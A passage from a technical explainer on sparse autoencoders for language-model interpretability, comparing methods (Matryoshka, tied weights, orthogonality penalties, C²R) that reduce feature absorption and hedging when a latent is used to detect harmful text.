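which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. If harm is present on 5% of tokens and poisoning on 1%, $\theta$ is about 13°, and the poisoning component is about 24% as large as the harm component. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single-latent SAE on features in the same proportions and measured about a quarter. A heavier L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire any more often.

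A hedged harm latent would still fire on poisoning, but also weakly, at 0.23, on a gardening article that contained only the poison direction. Hedging can also cause misses, because when two features rarely occur together, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other. If harmful text is rarely polite, for example, a harm latent might fire more weakly on a polite threat.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
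|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| What it distorts | The parent's encoder row and the child's decoder column | Both halves of the same latent |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training on 250 million tokens. For comparison, they trained the original SAE on the same tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. They looked only at decoder columns because absorption leaves the parent latent's column unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents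 or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE stays wide but has to reconstruct each activation several times, using progressively more of its latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used five nested dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Apart from a small term that prevents latents from going unused, the loss is

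$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \|a - \hat{a}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{a}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. A batch TopK limit keeps the latents sparse.

Suppose the harm latent is among the first 2,048 latents and the poisoning latent comes later. On a text about poisoning, whose activation is $f_1 + f_2$, the smallest dictionary can reconstruct the harm direction only if the harm latent fires. Its squared error is then 1, because it cannot reconstruct the poisoning direction. If the poisoning latent has absorbed harm, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither direction and its error is 2. In general, absorption to a degree $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the error of every dictionary that contains the harm latent but not the poisoning latent. Full absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now makes the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions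 worse.

This protection depends on the order of the latents. If the harm and poisoning latents first appear in the same dictionary, no dictionary contains one without the other, so the extra terms do not discourage absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy tree of features, where an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing when its children were active and the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing. They then tested it on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because a latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its latent for female names had no such gaps. This is one hand-picked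 example, but it concerns meaning instead of spelling, so it is closer to the case of harm and poisoning.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, trained on the same data in the same order.

| | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
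| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE showed far less feature absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions as from those of other designs. Training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested sparse probing on 35 tasks, including identifying professions, sentiment and languages. Probes on the most relevant latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with ordinary batch TopK SAEs at every L0, and better than with any of the other designs at low L0.

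Two further tests measured concept erasure. In the first, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender coincided, such as a set where every nurse was female. They ablated the latents that seemed to encode gender and checked whether the classifier became better at identifying profession. In the second, they ablated the latents for one class and checked whether this disrupted the classifier for that class without affecting the others. Matryoshka SAEs scored much higher than all six other designs on both tests. These results are encouraging for edits, because ablation removes a concept completely only if researchers have found every latent that carries it, and absorption hides some of them. But reduced splitting would also raise the scores, so the scores don't measure gaps in any one latent.

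Results from other studies are more mixed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested five designs on synthetic data with known features, and Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best even though they reconstructed the inputs poorly. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 tests, however, Matryoshka SAEs had more absorption than ordinary batch TopK SAEs on first letters and only somewhat less on families of words. The design's large advantage in Gemma therefore may not hold in other models.

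Matryoshka SAEs also hedge more, because each of their smaller dictionaries is in effect a narrow SAE. In the example above, the smallest dictionary has a harm latent but no poisoning latent, so mixing some poisoning into the harm latent lowers the error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the weights on the nested losses to balance absorption against hedging. This improved the latents, but both problems remained. A harm latent in a Matryoshka SAE might therefore miss fewer poisoning texts but give a less exact direction for edits.

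### Distilling a reusable core

Matryoshka SAEs still contain redundant latents, and different training runs can produce different latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to extract a small core of latents that remain useful across training runs. They scored each latent in the smallest dictionary by its estimated effect on the language model's predictions, calculated as the latent's activation times the gradient of the model's next-token loss along the latent's decoder direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze the encoder directions of that set, and retrained everything else from scratch.

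After seven rounds, the 197 latents selected in both of the last two were kept, and new SAEs were trained around them. The new SAEs did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption and a test of whether edits can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The latents were much harder for language models to describe at the lowest L0 values.

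The improvement may occur because the main version exempts the core from the cap on active latents. A core latent can then fire without taking a place from another latent, so absorbing it doesn't free a place. But Martin-Linares and Ling found similar trends when they applied the cap to every latent, so the exemption can't be the whole explanation.

Finding the core requires much more computation than training a single SAE, although later SAEs can reuse it with no extra computation. The selection rule may also exclude harm latents from the core. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise a latent's scores over many tokens using a high percentile, giving the 99th as an example. At the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens gets a score of zero, however important it is when it fires. A harm latent could easily be that rare in ordinary training text.

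### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the toy proof, absorption requires the harm latent to have different encoder and decoder directions. The latent detects $f_1 - f_2$ but writes $f_1$. An SAE with *tied weights* uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder, so the two directions can't differ. If the harm latent also wrote $f_1 - f_2$, it would subtract the poisoning direction from texts about theft, which don't contain it.

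Tying the weights eliminated absorption in the toy experiment with four features. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where superposition is unavoidable, but the SAE could no longer reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

Whether tied weights reduce absorption in a real language model still appears to be an open question. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used them for Pythia-70M, a very small model, partly because the directions that detect and define a feature should be similar, and partly to halve the memory needed. It came out a year before anyone had a measure of absorption. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trained tied SAEs on Pythia-70M, but evaluated them by their reconstructions, their effect on the model's predictions and the number of latents that never fire.

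When features overlap, the best direction for detecting one of them differs from the direction it adds to the activation, because a good detector avoids responding to the others. This is a good argument for keeping a latent's encoder and decoder directions separate. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between the two, and less for latents that closely resembled others. Some of this difference could be absorption, but some probably helps the SAE distinguish related concepts, and tying the weights would prevent both.

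Tying the encoder and decoder weights wouldn't prevent hedging, which distorts both in the same way. The single latent in the calculation above had tied weights and still mixed poisoning into harm.

### Penalising latents that overlap

Absorption also makes decoder columns overlap. In the toy model, the column for a fully absorbing poisoning latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the column for harm, compared with 0 when there is no absorption. An *orthogonality penalty* makes such overlaps costly. For a decoder matrix $D$, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds

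$$\lambda \sum_{i > j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

to the reconstruction loss, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder columns. Its aim is to let researchers edit one feature without disturbing others. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs of columns, so computing this sum in full would be expensive.

OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises cosine similarity between decoder columns to reduce absorption and related problems. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) accepts that this should discourage absorption and preserve reconstruction quality, but points out that it works indirectly, because the gap is in the encoder.

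The squared penalty may also be too weak in practice. It is 0.5 for the absorbing latent in the toy model, but it would be only 0.014 for the latent that absorbed "short", which had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction. A strong penalty could be a mistake for harm features, because the 55 harm probes that Shah and colleagues trained pointed in nearly the same direction. If the model represents harm this way, forcing the latents for different harms apart would move them away from the true directions.

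The penalty should help with hedging when several latents have mixed in the same missing feature, because their columns overlap and the penalty would push them apart. It may not help when only one latent has done so, because that latent's column may not overlap with any other.

Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, adds a penalty based on latents' activations across a batch of tokens. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar decoder column and penalises the sum of the two latents' norms. A latent's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. The penalty is multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of the two columns, so unrelated latents are largely exempt.

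For example, suppose a batch contains five harmful tokens, one of them about poisoning, and all decoder columns have length 1:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm latent's activations | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Poisoning latent's activation | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty | 6 | 5.41 |
| Sum of the two norms | 3.24 | 3.41 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the norms favour the clean solution. However, the sum of norms is lowest at a small amount of absorption,

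$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{r}}$$

where $r$ is the sum of the harm latent's squared activations on other harm, divided by the sum of the poisoning latent's squared activations before any absorption. Here $r$ is 4 and $\delta$ is a third. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio of about 82 in their SAEs, which would give a $\delta$ of about 0.1. The weighting by cosine similarity adds further pressure towards orthogonal columns. Their theoretical guarantee holds only above a threshold of this kind, which 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they examined met.

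Jin and colleagues report that C²R reduces both splitting and absorption while preserving reconstruction quality. How well it works for a harm latent would depend largely on which latents count as neighbours. For example, the column closest to the poisoning latent's might belong to a toxicology latent, and the penalty on the poisoning latent would then do little to stop it from absorbing the harm feature.

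### How the designs compare, and on what

The broadest comparison is still SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, but above 200 they often had no advantage. Absorption got worse in every design as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

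Good reconstruction didn't predict low absorption. Batch TopK SAEs reconstructed activations best at low L0, while Matryoshka SAEs ranked in the lower half. P-annealing SAEs, whose sparsity penalty gradually changes form during training, consistently absorbed less than Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Gated SAEs nonetheless reconstructed activations better than P-annealing SAEs.

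Basic ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found low absorption rates in the same kind of SAE, but they used a stricter count that left out partial absorption and small contributions from many latents. The SAEBench score includes both, and an SAE without a proper latent for the letter would produce many cases of each.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) takes a low absorption score to mean that the general latent is reliable. This inference is too strong even for spelling, where low absorption sometimes came with poor recall or many false alarms. A low score on first letters is even weaker evidence about harm features. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their absorption results rely mainly on first letters and mostly on one language model. Researchers still use the same test to evaluate newer designs, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns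 an explicit hierarchy of latents.

The Matryoshka results may not carry over to harm features. Nearly every English word has a first letter, so latents for letters can reduce the reconstruction error on a large share of tokens and are likely to be placed in the smallest dictionary. Harm is present much less often, so a harm latent may come later in the order, perhaps in the same group as the latents for poisoning and fraud, where the nested losses would not stop them from absorbing it. Researchers could check this by finding which group contains the harm latent and its likely children, then measuring absorption on labelled harmful texts.

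### Repairs that leave the SAE alone

A team that already has an SAE and knows its harm latent misses poisoning can add the poisoning latent to the monitor by hand. In the invented counts near the start, the harm latent caught 80 of 100 harmful texts and raised five false alarms. Suppose the poisoning latent catches the other 20 but also fires on 20 more harmless texts about gardening and toxicology. Recall rises to 100%, while precision falls from 94% to 80%. This repair does not cover kinds of harm that nobody thought of.

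Using a larger group of latents requires less knowledge of that sort, but it requires labelled texts to decide which latents to include and how much weight to give each. The group may also have to be very large, because dozens of latents can share the absorbed cases of a single letter. The subspace-aware SAEs described earlier learn their groups during training, but using them requires training a new SAE.

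Another option is to keep the harm latent's decoder column and ignore its encoder. In the toy model, absorption leaves that column clean, so projecting the activation onto it gives 1 for poisoning and 1 for other harm. This method needs no list of subtypes, and it needs labelled texts only to choose an alarm threshold. However, because the decoder column isn't designed for detection, it may respond to overlapping features that the encoder had learned to ignore. Hedging may also have mixed other concepts into it.

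The direction can also come from labelled examples, without an SAE. The simplest method, *difference in means*, subtracts the average activation on harmless texts from the average on harmful ones. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) note in *AbsTopK* that this method needs a labelled dataset for each concept and normally gives only one direction, but that earlier studies found it better than SAEs for steering. They claim that their own design, which lets latents take negative values so that one latent can represent a pair of opposites, matches or surpasses difference in means. A trained linear probe also needs labelled data for each concept, and dense probes have generally been more accurate than single latents on harmful requests.

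How carefully the labels must cover the subtypes depends on how the model represents harm. If all harmful texts share a direction, the difference in means will contain it, and the resulting detector can recognise poisoning even without examples of it. If the model represents each kind of harm separately, the difference in means is an average of those directions, weighted by the number of examples. With one poisoning text in every 100 harmful ones, the poisoning direction would have a weight of only 0.01, and the detector would probably miss it. The team would then need labels for each subtype, and an SAE could help it decide which subtypes to label. Martin-Linares and Ling observe that the clearest advantage of SAEs is that they can reveal structure nobody has labelled. If the team finds a latent for poisoning, it can collect examples of poisoning even if the harm latent never fires on poisoning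 texts.
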